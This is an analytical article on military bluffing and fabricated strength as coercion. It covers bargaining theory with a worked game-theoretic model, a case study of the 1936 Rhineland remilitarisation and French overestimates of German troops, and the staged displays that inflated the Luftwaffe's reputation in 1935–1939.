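# Bluffing and fabricated military strength as a substitute for real coercive force

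## What a military bluff is and when it can succeed

A military bluff is a threat that a state could not, or would not, carry out as stated. Governments have bluffed to take territory, to keep enemy divisions away from a battle and to unnerve officials in a neighbouring country. They have often supported the threat with fabricated strength, meaning false claims or evidence that make their forces seem larger, better or more ready than they are. These have included inflated aircraft numbers, dummy equipment, scripted radio traffic and, most recently, AI-generated pictures.

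Bluffing is a form of coercion, which means getting an opponent to act or refrain from acting by threatening harm rather than inflicting defeat. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the modern study of coercion to the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). The opening chapter of Schelling's book, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, contrasts coercion with brute force. A strong enough army can take a province whatever the defenders think, but a coercer must make them believe that harm is coming and that they can avoid it by giving way. One of Schelling's examples is Denmark, which submitted because of the violence Germany held in reserve, although it came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards.

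To judge a threat, the target has to estimate both the coercer's capability, or what it is able to do, and its resolve, or what it is willing to do. A bluff can misstate either. A government that threatens a year of bombardment with only a week's supply of shells misstates its capability. If it has enough shells but has privately decided not to fire, it misstates its resolve. As Slantchev (2010) points out in *Feigning Weakness*, outsiders can usually observe capability more readily than resolve. A lie about resolve is therefore harder to catch.

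Subversion means changing another country's government or policy from within by covert political means, such as a foreign intelligence service paying ministers and colonels to bring down their own prime minister. Such campaigns have usually relied on coercive backing, meaning outside force, real or believed, that makes officials and officers give way. Schelling quotes Hitler telling the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, that he needed only to give an order and the defences on the frontier would vanish overnight. This threat could put pressure on Schuschnigg before Hitler gave any order. If people in his position give way because they believe in the outside force, the force itself may be partly dispensable, and past bluffs are the best available evidence of how far belief can replace it.

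### Why governments misstate their strength

In Schelling's account, threatened violence works through what the victim believes the coercer can inflict or withhold, and it works best when nobody has to inflict it. Bluffers can exploit this because a successful threat is never tested. Once the target gives way, the record looks the same whether the threat was real or empty, and the target may not learn for years which it was.

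A government that exaggerates its military strength can get a better settlement without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, notes that war destroys value, so two governments that agree on its likely result should both prefer a settlement that avoids the loss. He imagines them dividing $100, with fighting costing each side $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each (half of 100, less 20), so each should accept any split that gives it at least $30. Suppose one government falsely convinces the other that its own chance of winning is 70 per cent. War then seems worth only $10 to the other side, which should settle for $10 instead of holding out for $30. The most the exaggerator can get rises from $70 to $90.

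Fearon asks why the two governments cannot simply tell each other the truth and settle. He answers that leaders have private information about their forces and their willingness to fight, and that they have an incentive to misrepresent it because looking stronger or more determined brings a better deal. The explanation requires both conditions. If a government could reduce an opponent's demands just by announcing that it would fight, every government would make the announcement, whatever it intended, and the opponent would learn nothing from it. In Fearon's model, the costless announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

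Because governments sometimes bluff, others may not believe a true warning. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

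A threat is informative only if it comes with a step that a weaker or less willing state would not want to take. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign land, and making it politically damaging at home to back down. None of them makes bargaining safe. Some of the most convincing, such as mobilisation, work because they create a real danger of war, and a determined government may deliberately take that risk to show its resolve.

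Scholars disagree about how much weight plain words carry. Fearon himself allows that reputation can give them weight when the same states deal with each other repeatedly. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, goes further, with a model in which a threatened state can build arms, realign its alliances or strike first, as well as yield or stand firm. In this model, an adversary's words alone can shift beliefs about its intentions. A plausible reading is that a threat carries a risk if it may provoke such reactions, so a government has some reason not to make it idly.

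Robert Jervis, a political scientist who worked on perception in international politics, drew the underlying distinction in 1970. In *Robert Jervis*, a survey of his work, Snyder describes it as one between signals, which a state can send with little effort, and indices, which are too difficult to fake or too integral to what the state is. A diplomatic note is a signal, and a railway line full of troop trains is an index. Fabricated strength is best understood as a forged index. The bluffer wants the target to reason as Fearon's rational opponent would and conclude that no weak state could mount such a display, when in fact the display took very few resources.

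### Why a strong state may prefer to look weak

Slantchev argues that strong states sometimes do not want to look strong, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. His case is Korea in the autumn of 1950, when American leaders were deciding whether to push north of the 38th parallel. They looked for the preparations that China would have to make if it meant to fight, and saw propaganda, some contradictory messages and a token force of "volunteers". In late November the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops, and General MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas. By then China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They marched over mountain roads and hid by day, and any unit that had to move in daylight was under orders to stand still when aircraft appeared.

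Costly signaling theory makes China's concealment puzzling, because China wanted to keep American forces away from its border and a conspicuous early deployment might have done so. Slantchev argues that such a display would also have shown the Americans where to bomb and how hard to prepare. In his model, one state, which may be strong or weak, makes a demand, and its opponent, if it refuses, decides whether to buy extra arms before the fighting starts. The arms are worth buying only against a strong state. A strong state that reveals its strength can get better terms, but it faces a prepared enemy if bargaining fails. In equilibrium it therefore sometimes makes the large demand that only a strong state would risk, and sometimes copies the modest demand of a weak one. Counterintuitively, the more damage a strong state could do to an unprepared opponent, the less often it feigns weakness,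 because an opponent with so much to lose arms on slight suspicion and the deception no longer helps.

In Fearon's account, Russian leaders were almost certain before the 1904 war with Japan that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate because Russia had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and explaining its plan of attack would have ruined it.

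A government trying to detect a bluff cannot reliably infer strength from a rival's boasts or weakness from its silence.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how often a rational target should fall for a bluff. A coercer makes a demand, and the target does not know whether the coercer is strong, meaning able and willing to carry out its threat, or weak. Before any threat, the target believes the coercer is strong with probability p. The target loses C if it yields. If it resists, it loses L when the coercer is strong and nothing when the coercer is weak. A strong coercer always threatens, while a weak one can either bluff by threatening too or keep quiet.

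A target that yields to a threat loses C for certain. If it resists, its expected loss is L multiplied by the probability, after hearing the threat, that the coercer is strong. The target should yield when that probability is greater than C/L. With C = 40 and L = 100, the threshold is 0.4, so the target will yield to some threats that it thinks are probably empty, because resisting a real one would be much worse than yielding.

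Now set p at 0.2. If weak coercers never bluffed, any threat would prove strength, the target would always yield, and every weak coercer would want to start bluffing. If they all bluffed all the time, a threat would tell the target nothing. Its belief would stay at 0.2, it would resist, and every bluff would fail. The stable outcome lies between the two, with weak coercers bluffing just often enough to leave the target undecided. Call the probability that a weak coercer bluffs b. By Bayes' rule, the target's belief after a threat is

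p / (p + (1 − p) × b) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × b).

Setting this equal to the threshold of 0.4 gives b = 0.375.

The target, in turn, has to keep the weak coercer undecided about whether to bluff. Calling a bluff means resisting in a way that forces the other side to act on its threat or back down. Suppose the coercer gains 40 if its bluff succeeds and loses 60 if the bluff is called. If the target resists with probability r, bluffing breaks even when 40 × (1 − r) = 60 × r, so r = 0.4.

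In 100 such crises, 20 involve strong coercers, all of whom threaten. Of the 80 weak coercers, 30 bluff and 50 stay quiet. The target resists two threats in five, so it calls 12 of the 30 bluffs and gives in to the other 18. It also resists 8 of the 20 real threats and suffers the full loss each time. All these choices are rational. The target's losses total 2,000, compared with 800 if it could tell strong coercers from weak ones and yield only to the strong.

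When p is above the threshold, meaning the target already thinks the coercer is more than 40 per cent likely to be strong, the target will yield even if it knows that every weak coercer is bluffing.

| Belief before the threat (p) | Weak coercers that bluff | Share of threats that are empty | Target resists | Average gain to a weak coercer from bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 60% | 40% | 0 |
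| 0.2 | 37.5% | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 64% | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | never | 40 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 30% | never | 40 |

A weak coercer gains nothing on average by bluffing if the target's confidence in its strength is below a certain threshold, because the target resists just often enough to offset the gains from successful bluffs. Above that threshold, the target always gives in. A weak state fabricates evidence of its strength to raise the target's confidence above the threshold before making its demand.

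Inconclusive evidence can be enough to make a bluff safe. Suppose the target again starts with a belief of 0.2 that the coercer is strong, then sees photographs of new missile batteries. If it thinks that any strong coercer could show such pictures but only one weak coercer in four could, its belief rises to 0.5, above the 0.4 threshold, and the bluff is safe. If it thinks that half of the weak ones could, its belief reaches only 0.33 and the bluff stays risky. The break-even point is three weak coercers in eight. If it thinks that anyone could produce the pictures, its belief does not change. The result therefore depends on how hard the target thinks the pictures are to fake, and a bluffer gains most when the target overestimates the difficulty. A bluffer can also lower the threshold. Halving the demand to C = 20, or persuading the target that the harm would be 200 instead of 100, lowers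 it from 0.4 to 0.2.

Real crises differ from the model, mostly in ways that hurt the bluffer. The coercer may not know C, the target's loss from yielding. *Goliath's Curse* (2010), an article on threats meant to make a state change course, argues that targets count the damage to their reputation when they appease an aggressor, and that militarily powerful challengers are especially prone to underestimate that damage. It illustrates this with the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. In the numbers above, a target that privately counts yielding as a loss of 80 has a threshold of 0.8, so it will refuse a bluffer who has raised its belief only to 0.5. A target can also arm or find allies instead of yielding or resisting, as Trager's threatened states do, in which case a convincing display of strength leaves the bluffer facing a stronger opponent than before.

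Slantchev's work raises two further difficulties. The first is that the example has the structure of what he calls a semi-separating or bluffing equilibrium, in which strong states always make the big demand and weak ones sometimes imitate them. In his own model, he finds this outcome less convincing than the one in which strong states feign weakness, partly because it holds only if the strong state cannot distinguish itself by demanding more and running a bigger risk. If it can, the bluffer has to imitate that too. The second difficulty is that strong coercers may also stay silent. If they threaten in only half of the crises, weak ones can bluff only half as often, and a coercer that makes no threat still has about a 13 per cent chance of being strong.

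### Five conditions for a successful bluff

In the model, a bluff succeeds if the target's belief in the threat stays above a threshold for long enough. Five conditions make this more likely. None is strictly necessary, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

The most obvious condition for success is that *the target cannot check*. The target can learn the true balance of forces through reconnaissance, agents, inspection or fighting. American aircraft flew over the roads during the Chinese march into Korea and saw nobody, which shows how much can depend on blocking one of these sources. A bluffer has the opposite problem of hiding an absence of forces, and an empty field is easy to photograph. Bluffs about resolve are safer in this respect because resolve cannot be photographed.

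It also helps if *the evidence comes through channels the target trusts*. A boast in a speech comes from the party with the strongest motive to lie, and Fearon's argument explains why a sensible opponent ignores it. The target does not discount the same claim in this way when it comes from its own agent, or from its own analysts after weeks of piecing together radio intercepts. The best place for a false division is the target's order of battle, the list its intelligence service keeps of an opponent's units, their strength and their locations. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that perceptual biases and organisational practices shape which indicators observers find credible, and that leaders and their intelligence services can differ over them. A deceiver who has convinced the analysts may therefore not have convinced the person who decides. To find out, the deceiver needs feedback,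 meaning information on whether the target believes the story.

A third condition is that *the story fits what the target already fears*. In the model, this is a high initial p. The first hypothesis in Jervis (1968), *Hypotheses on Misperception*, is that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories and images they already hold. Jervis adds that people err more often by clinging to a view than by dropping it too readily, and that they fit contrary facts into their existing view more easily when the facts arrive bit by bit. If the truth leaks out through a series of doubtful reports, the bluff may therefore survive when a single complete account would have ended it. Expectations can also work against the bluffer, because a target that is sure of its opponent's weakness will explain away a display of strength, even a real one.

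A wholly invented force is easy to expose, so a bluff should include some real strength. Schelling notes that states often communicate their power to hurt by using some of it. American guns, for example, had pounded Vera Cruz into submission a month before the Mexican government had to consider what might happen to Mexico City. A bluffer can get a similar effect from a few real aircraft, or from one real division among several imaginary ones. A target that investigates can then find real forces, and a lie about how many there are is harder to disprove than a lie about whether any exist.

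The last condition is that *nobody calls the bluff in time*. A deception has to hold only until the target has made its concession, or until the battle it was meant to influence is over, and exposure after that may do the bluffer little harm. A bluff is therefore easier to sustain in a short crisis than in a long one. The number of opponents also matters. If a bluff has to work on two governments at once, and each resists 40 per cent of the time independently of the other, the chance that both give way is 36 per cent, and with three it is about 22 per cent. Allies who consult each other do not decide independently, and they can talk one another out of resisting as easily as into it.

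## The Rhineland, March 1936

The demilitarised zone covered all German territory west of the Rhine and a strip 50 kilometres wide along the east bank. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) barred Germany from keeping troops or building fortifications there. Germany voluntarily accepted the same ban in the Locarno treaty of 1925, with Britain and Italy as guarantors. The last Allied occupation troops left in 1930. Watt (1956) observes in *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland* that the zone was France's one remaining assurance that the next war with Germany would take place on German soil. According to Parker (1956) in *The First Capitulation*, sending troops into the zone allowed Germany to assemble an attack in the west about a hundred miles further forward.

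Hitler had at first meant to act in the spring of 1937, but in February 1936 he brought the date forward. Ulrich von Hassell, his ambassador in Rome, recorded his reasons in notes quoted in Giro's *Frankreich und die Remilitarisierung des Rheinlandes* (2005). Hitler thought that Britain was militarily weak and had other worries, and that French politics were in disarray. He did not expect a military response, though he thought economic sanctions possible. He also had a pretext, because the French parliament was about to ratify a mutual assistance pact with the Soviet Union, which Germany claimed was incompatible with Locarno. Hitler refused to warn Paris against ratification because he wanted it to go through. The Chamber of Deputies approved the pact on 27 February, and he issued the final orders on 2 March.

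Hitler relied on surprise. Braubach (1956), in *Der Einmarsch deutscher Truppen in die entmilitarisierte Zone am Rhein*, suggests that he chose a Saturday because the democracies' leading politicians would be away for the weekend. On the morning of 7 March, officials flew Berlin journalists to the Rhine after telling them they were going to a ship launch in Hamburg. At 9.45 a.m. French military intelligence was still passing on forecasts that German troops would enter the zone on 12 or 15 March, or on 1 April, along with a newspaper's report that they were already there.

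German soldiers in Cologne waited on the east bank of the Rhine until midday, when Hitler told the Reichstag that they were crossing the bridges. In the same speech he offered France and Belgium a non-aggression pact and a new demilitarised zone on both sides of the border, and said that Germany was ready to return to the League of Nations.

The force consisted of 19 infantry battalions and 13 artillery units. Only three battalions, of at most 800 men each, went forward to the western cities of Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken. Another 30,000 or so men of the Landespolizei, a state police force with military equipment, were already stationed in the zone. The Army Heritage Center Foundation's bibliography *Rhineland Occupation* cites the historian Robert O'Neill's claim that these police became four infantry divisions at noon that day.

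### How the French count reached 265,000

French intelligence put German strength in the Rhineland at 265,000. Watt gives the real figure as about 35,000 and explains that the French analysts had also counted the members of every Nazi party organisation in the region.

The real size of the German force is uncertain. Watt's figure of 35,000 includes the armed police, but an article from the U.S. Naval Institute gives the same number for the army battalions alone and adds 30,000 or more police. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection, gives about 30,000 soldiers. At 800 men each, 19 infantry battalions would total about 15,000 men, not counting artillery, which makes Watt's figure more plausible.

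| Men | Who is in the count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2,400 | The three battalions sent to Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken | Calculated from Giro |
| About 35,000 | Army units and armed police | Watt |
| About 65,000 | Army units (35,000) and police (30,000 or more) | Calculated from U.S. Naval Institute |
| About 100,000 | The same, a few weeks later, with other paramilitary bodies | U.S. Naval Institute |
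| 265,000 | The French estimate, with all party organisations | Watt |

The French military attaché in Berlin was right to insist on counting the police, since they had military equipment and the army soon absorbed them. The French also counted paramilitary bodies, including the SS, the Labour Service and the NSKK, which Parker describes as a volunteer motorcycle corps. Some of their members might have made useful soldiers after a few months, and the army did take in men from several of these organisations in the following weeks. But the French were wrong to count them as troops whom a French column would have met on the first day.

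German officials tried to make the force look small, so the inflated number did not come from them. The American correspondent William Shirer heard that the German foreign ministry had told the French ambassador, André François-Poncet, first that 2,000 men were involved and later that 9,500 were. The propaganda ministry ordered newspapers to avoid a martial tone and forbade them to publish a list of the units. A few days later the war ministry wanted articles pointing out that French troops of all arms faced a single harmless battalion at Saarbrücken, which was busy training recruits. Editors had to word this carefully so that the French would not think Germany felt weak or had "cold feet".

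By understating the size of its force, Germany may have raised the French estimate of it. François-Poncet could see that soldiers were moving into their pre-war garrisons throughout the zone, and he told Paris that the operation was far more than symbolic. An observer who knows that the official figure is too low, but has no list of units to correct it with, can easily guess too high. The French also tended to overestimate German strength in general. *Contingency Plans for War in Western Europe, 1920-1940* (Jacobsen, Levine and Schwabe, 1985), a RAND Corporation study, finds that French estimates of German armaments were excessive both before and after Hitler came to power.

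### Whether Germany was bluffing

Germany issued no ultimatum, but the presence of its troops was a threat, because France could not remove them without risking a fight that might grow into a war. The threat was a bluff if Hitler would have withdrawn when the French advanced, or if his troops could not have put up serious resistance.

Much of the case that the march was a bluff comes from what Germans said later. Paul Schmidt, Hitler's interpreter, recalled hearing him say that the 48 hours after the march were the most nerve-racking of his life. Hitler said that if the French had moved in, the Germans would have had to retreat in disgrace because they were too weak for even moderate resistance. General Alfred Jodl testified at Nuremberg that "the French covering army alone could have blown us to pieces." The tank commander Heinz Guderian said after the war that French intervention would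 have brought Hitler down.

These statements are not entirely reliable. Hitler's story made him look daring. Jodl was on trial, and Giro suspects that he was trying to shift responsibility for what came later onto others. The covering army, or *couverture*, was the last stage of readiness before general mobilisation, and it did not yet exist on 7 March. Watt says that it would have produced about 750,000 men, while Giro gives about 60 divisions and 1.5 million men. Giro thinks that by this Jodl probably meant only the regular garrison of the Maginot Line, the belt of fortifications on France's eastern frontier. General Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, thought that Field Marshal Keitel, who had said something similar at Nuremberg, merely wanted to make the French army look ridiculous.

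The signs of alarm at the time are better evidence. According to Watt, Hitler lost his nerve on 5 March, when he imagined that London and Paris had learned of the plan, and he discussed cancelling it. About a week later the service attachés at the German embassy in London telegraphed that war and peace were about equally likely. Werner von Blomberg, the war minister, then wanted to pull the garrisons out of Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken, but Hitler ignored him. Giro connects Blomberg's alarm with Gamelin's decision to reinforce the Maginot Line with thirteen divisions. If Giro is right, a purely defensive French move was enough to frighten the German war minister.

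Many accounts add that the troops had orders to withdraw if France intervened. Watt stated this in 1956, and the Anne Frank House's *Hitler's first military action* still repeats it, with a figure of only 3,000 soldiers. Lemay (2006), in *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936*, calls it a legend and finds that the Wehrmacht never received an order to evacuate the Rhineland if France reacted strongly. Watt had changed his position by then. Giro lists Watt's 1966 article on the German plans among the studies that deny that Germany would have retreated without a fight, along with work by the historians James Emmerson and Stephen Schuker.

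Some of the disagreement may come from confusing a partial withdrawal with a withdrawal from the whole zone. Blomberg wanted to bring back three exposed battalions and leave the other sixteen in the zone. A commander could give up Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken and still mean to fight further back. Jodl's remark is also compatible with Lemay's finding, since an army can have no order to retreat and still be too weak to hold its ground. Lemay's finding is evidence against the simplest version of the bluff, in which Hitler had arranged his retreat in advance. It does not show what he would have done if French troops had entered Saarbrücken, which he may not have known himself.

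Lemay also disputes the belief that Hitler acted against the will of his generals, arguing that they had been asking for the remilitarisation since the end of 1933. Older accounts stress the generals' fear. Jodl compared the mood among the officers to that of a gambler who stakes his whole fortune on red or black at roulette, and Erich von Manstein, then head of the operations branch, insisted that the army had not demanded the occupation. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since the generals wanted the Rhineland but thought March 1936 was too early. Braubach, who reports both remarks, also says that the army leadership shared Hitler's aim and objected only to the method, because it feared countermeasures that Germany could not resist.

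French intelligence had overestimated German capability, and some German officers had overestimated French resolve just as badly. General Walter von Reichenau told a government committee in June 1935 that France was only waiting for Germany's next breach of the treaties to mobilise.

Hitler may have had better information than Reichenau. The historian Zachary Shore has argued that German intelligence about French intentions made the gamble less risky than it looked. On 10 January 1936 the foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, received a report from Gottfried Aschmann, the head of his press division, who had just been in Paris. Jean Montiny, a politician close to the prime minister, Pierre Laval, had told Aschmann that France would do nothing if Germany remilitarised the Rhineland. Neurath seems not to have shown Hitler the report, but he repeatedly assured him that the French would not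 march. He didn't say how he knew, which made his instincts look remarkable. Hitler therefore had Neurath's assurance without the evidence behind it, which would explain why he could be both confident and frightened.

Giro collects other possible leaks. In one, a French aristocrat who admired Hitler passed on a remark by General Maurin, the war minister, who doubted that France would do anything. In another, the socialist leader Léon Blum revealed to German visitors that the French army had abandoned offensive planning. Giro warns that these stories are unconfirmed and could not have removed the German leadership's doubts.

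If Neurath's assurances did carry weight, Hitler succeeded mainly by judging French resolve correctly. He did not need France to believe he had a quarter of a million men in the zone, and his press office was playing down the size of the force.

### Did the numbers stop France?

French ministers had expected the move. In January they pressed the army to study countermeasures, but a month later it still had no plan, and Gamelin was stressing that action would make enormous demands, including calling up reserves and mobilising industry. When the cabinet met at 10 a.m. on 7 March, Georges Mandel, one of its strongest personalities, demanded immediate mobilisation, but the service chiefs were discouraging. Watt writes that this contrast between "bellicose civilians and pacifist warriors" marked every French cabinet meeting in the crisis.

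The ministers met again at six that evening, without Mandel. The air force and navy said they could not act unless France mobilised completely, which everyone seemed to agree would be an economic disaster. Gamelin said the *couverture* was possible. Watt introduces the figure of 265,000 at this point, and it plainly suited Gamelin, who had been telling ministers for weeks that any operation would have to be large. But the army was reluctant before it had that estimate. The service chiefs had already discouraged action that morning, hours after the first troops moved, when nobody in Paris could have counted them carefully.

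It is hard to establish how forcefully Gamelin pressed his case, because he later wrote his own version, which Parker compares with other testimony. In his memoirs Gamelin described a meeting on 9 March at which he told his senior commanders to be ready. General Tony Albord, who was there, remembered a "depressed and depressing account" of what the army could do. Albert Sarraut, the prime minister, did not remember receiving one of the documents that Gamelin printed in his memoirs, although he did not deny that it was genuine.

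On 8 March French newspapers on both right and left opposed action. Pierre-Étienne Flandin, the foreign minister, urged the cabinet to act but then gave way to the service ministers. Maurin reportedly said that mobilising would hurt morale, since it was obvious that nothing would follow. The cabinet decided to take the matter to the League of Nations. That evening Sarraut declared on the radio that France could not leave Strasbourg under German guns.

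The French army had no small, ready force to send. Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to the law of 1927–28, which cut military service to one year and left a peacetime army only large enough to train conscripts and hold the frontier until the reserves arrived. From then on, French plans let the government either mobilise the whole army or do nothing. They also blame the habit of overestimating German strength, which seemed to rule out any limited response. On this account, the inflated estimates did the most harm before March 1936, by helping to persuade the French army that it had no use for a smaller force.

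Gamelin estimated that full mobilisation would cost 30 million francs a day, at a time when France was in a financial crisis and seven weeks from a general election. There was also a danger that Germany would fight, and its few battalions in the Rhineland were the forward edge of a much larger army. Parker estimates that this army had about 800,000 men in the autumn of 1935, many of them poorly trained, and no trained reserves. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 425,800, including paramilitary and labour units. By either figure, it was prudent for a French general to prepare for more than a skirmish, whatever he believed about the SS and the motorcyclists.

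Britain, which already feared German bombers, tried to hold France back. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, insisted on consultation before France did anything. On 9 March the British newspapers, from the Labour-supporting *Daily Herald* to the Conservative *Morning Post*, all opposed action. When Flandin went to London later that week, Lord Lothian told him that the Germans were only going into "their own back garden". By Flandin's account, the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, said that Britain was in no state to go to war and could not accept any policy that risked one. In the later staff talks Britain could promise France only two divisions within fifteen days.

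On 10 March Flandin asked for what amounted to an ultimatum, and the French cabinet met again that evening. Gamelin was now prepared to consider a march into the Saarland and, if the Germans resisted, an advance through Belgium to the Rhineland plain. The French foreign ministry replied that France could do this only with the backing of the League or the Locarno powers, because otherwise it would look like the aggressor. Germany had one battalion in the Saarland, but because the objection was diplomatic, ministers would still have been waiting for British support even if they had believed the true figure.

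Historians disagree about how much freedom France had. Parker thinks that a large attack by the *couverture* promised success, with the Polish and Czech armies available to tip the balance further, and that disrupting a later general mobilisation would not have mattered. He lays much of the blame on Flandin. Jean Zay, who had experience of cabinet government, wrote that a minister with a firm proposal in his own field always got his way, and that Flandin had proposed nothing. Watt is kinder to Flandin, whom he calls an active if unsuccessful diplomat. Schuker, who worked from French records, emphasises money and military analysis. According to Giro, Schuker, Emmerson and Watt in his later work all held that France could hardly have acted otherwise and that the chance to stop Hitler without risking a major war had already passed.

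The evidence from that week suggests that the figure of 265,000 was more an excuse than a cause. The service chiefs had already refused to act, and the figure reinforced their refusal and gave ministers a respectable reason for it. It may still have had a small effect, since it made Mandel's position harder to argue. France had reason to give way even to an opponent it considered fairly weak, because British opinion and Hitler's peace offers made yielding look like a small loss, and the memory of 1914–18 made a fight look ruinous.

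Paris had better information. The French attaché had listed the police separately from the army. On 8 March the French consul-general in Cologne, Jean Dobler, told Flandin that the German army was not ready for war, that the population was not wholeheartedly behind Hitler, and that the moment favoured French intervention. He warned that France would lose all credit in Germany unless it reacted immediately, unanimously and very firmly. Dobler had also stressed how large the occupation was, so his advice did not depend on a low count of German forces.

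The French cabinet referred the matter to the League within a day, so a correct count of German troops would have come too late to help those who wanted to act. On 12 March the German ambassador in London offered not to reinforce the garrisons or station troops near the frontier if France and Belgium would do the same. Watt sees the offer as a way to stop the French from assembling the troops they would need to force a withdrawal. The League Council found Germany in breach of Locarno on 19 March and imposed no sanctions. By then the German army was absorbing the paramilitary units, so the French estimate became somewhat more accurate each week.

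The public learned how weak the German force had been mainly from the Nuremberg trials and the French parliamentary inquiry that began in 1947. Louis Marin, a former minister, told the inquiry that France had missed an extraordinary chance to be rid of Hitler and that those who had done nothing bore a terrible responsibility.

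## The reputation of the German air force, 1935–1939

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force, but German governments spent most of the next sixteen years building one in secret. Hitler began to boast about it in the spring of 1935.

From the 1920s German pilots trained secretly at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where Allied arms inspectors could not go. The defence ministry disguised its aviation staff as an inspectorate of weapons schools, placed former military pilots with the airline Lufthansa, and paid for this by padding its budget requests for parts and labour. The inspectors made more than 800 visits in six weeks of 1924 alone. When they left in January 1927 they concluded that Germany had never meant to disarm, but London and Paris took little notice. The Nazi government at first continued to make Germany look weak. In 1933 it announced that foreign bombers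 had dropped leaflets on Berlin. No such flight had taken place, but Hitler used the story to argue that Germany was defenceless.

According to Murray's *Strategy for Defeat* (1983), the Luftwaffe, as the new service called itself, was meant from the start to deter France and Poland from attacking Germany before it had rearmed. Secrecy worked against this purpose, and it stopped being useful once the force was large enough to notice. In March 1935 the government announced the Luftwaffe's existence, and later that month Hitler told the visiting British foreign secretary, John Simon, that it had reached parity with Britain's Royal Air Force.

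Production figures make this very doubtful. ibiblio's *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34* lists no combat aircraft built in 1933, 840 in 1934 and 1,823 in 1935. Even if production was spread evenly over 1935, factories had built fewer than 1,300 by the end of March, including aircraft that had since crashed or gone to flying schools. A year later, the Luftwaffe's staff concluded from a war game that German air rearmament was still insufficient and that the Luftwaffe was inferior to the French air force.

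The claim still embarrassed the British government. Stanley Baldwin, who became prime minister again that June, had assured the public that Britain was ahead. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Air Staff had been confident that Germany could offer no serious challenge before the end of 1936. A cabinet committee on air parity was meeting by 1 May. British ministers could not dismiss Hitler's claim, because Germany's aircraft industry really was growing fast.

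### What visitors saw

Luftwaffe officials staged mass flypasts for the German public and foreign observers. They repainted Ju 52 transports to look like newly built bombers and sent up modern-looking He 51 and Ar 65 fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. The Ju 52 served as a stopgap bomber but was poor in that role. After it flew in the Spanish Civil War, the Luftwaffe soon went back to using it as a transport.

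Other displays exaggerated performance. The Do 17 bomber outpaced several foreign fighters at air shows, but the demonstration aircraft was built by hand, and the production version had smaller engines and was considerably slower. HistoryNet describes a similar trick with the He 100, a fighter the Luftwaffe did not want. One He 100 set a speed record with clipped wings and a special engine that could deliver its full power only briefly. The Deutsches Museum in Munich displayed the record-breaker's wings on an ordinary fuselage with a stock engine, and foreigners concluded that any He 100 could fly that fast.

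Germany continued to hide parts of its rearmament while showing off its air force. The He 111 entered service as a Lufthansa airliner, with a smoking lounge where the military version would carry its bombs. The published military budget for 1936 was about 340 million reichsmarks, and the secret one was more than three billion. A foreign analyst could therefore mistake a bomber for an airliner or a transport for a bomber.

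Expert visitors mattered more than crowds because their own governments trusted them. Charles Lindbergh, the American who had made the first solo non-stop flight across the Atlantic, visited Germany several times in the later 1930s with the help of Truman Smith, the American military attaché. According to Weapons and Warfare, he apparently had wide access to new aircraft and units, and the Germans let him fly some of the machines. The aircraft were real and many were good. Lindbergh could judge them from the cockpit, but a guided visitor had no comparable way to check a production rate. He still came away sure that German factories could build them in great numbers, and he told British and French officials that fighting Germany would be foolhardy. In 1938, German factories delivered 5,235 aircraft, 3,350 of them combat types, and missed every version of that year's production plan.

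General Joseph Vuillemin, the chief of the French air staff, visited Germany in August 1938, while the German army was holding well-publicised manoeuvres to show that it could invade Czechoslovakia. The Spectator's *The German Transatlantic Flight* (1938) noted his friendly reception. According to Phillips (2018), in *eighty years ago berlin shares plummet*, his hosts gave him a full display of the Luftwaffe's strength, and he reported to Paris that the French air force would barely survive a week against it. According to Murray, his estimate was two weeks.

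Vuillemin saw the aircraft that were fit to show. On 1 August, according to Murray, only 57 per cent of the whole force was serviceable, and trained crews were scarcer still:

| August 1938 | Aircraft serviceable | Crews authorised | Crews fully operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 49% | 1,409 | 378 (27%) |
| Fighters | 70% | 938 | 537 (57%) |
| Whole force | 57% | 3,714 | 1,432 (39%) |

The Luftwaffe was changing over to a new generation of aircraft and had many accidents and few spare parts. It raised serviceability to a respectable level by the end of September, but only by drastically cutting flying and training. Its supply chief later reported that front-line units had had no reserve aircraft. A visitor shown a few chosen airfields could hardly have discovered any of this.

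### The numbers and what they left out

French intelligence had early details of a German programme to build about 4,000 aircraft over 1934 and 1935, probably from a source inside the German air ministry. German factories delivered 5,151 in those two years, just over half of them combat types, so the French did not overestimate the programme. Roberta Wohlstetter, a scholar of intelligence failures, argued that British estimates of operable German aircraft stayed low throughout the 1930s because higher ones would have obliged ministers to act. Another reading is that British analysts accepted low figures for years and then switched to inflated ones within months.

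By the end of the decade, published guesses ran "from the extremely cautious to the fantastic and even ridiculous", according to *The Production of Military Aeroplanes* (1939), an article in an engineering journal. Some of the figures came from Germany, and a June 1939 newspaper article in New Zealand's Papers Past archive traced two of them. A paper close to Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, had approvingly reprinted an Italian estimate that Germany had 3,000 first-line aircraft at the time of Munich. German officials had also told an American editor that they were building 800 aircraft a month. The figure of 4,300 for 1939 is from Martin Gilbert, Winston Churchill's biographer, who offered it after the war as proof that Churchill's warnings had been right. Overy's *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939* (1984) corrected him.

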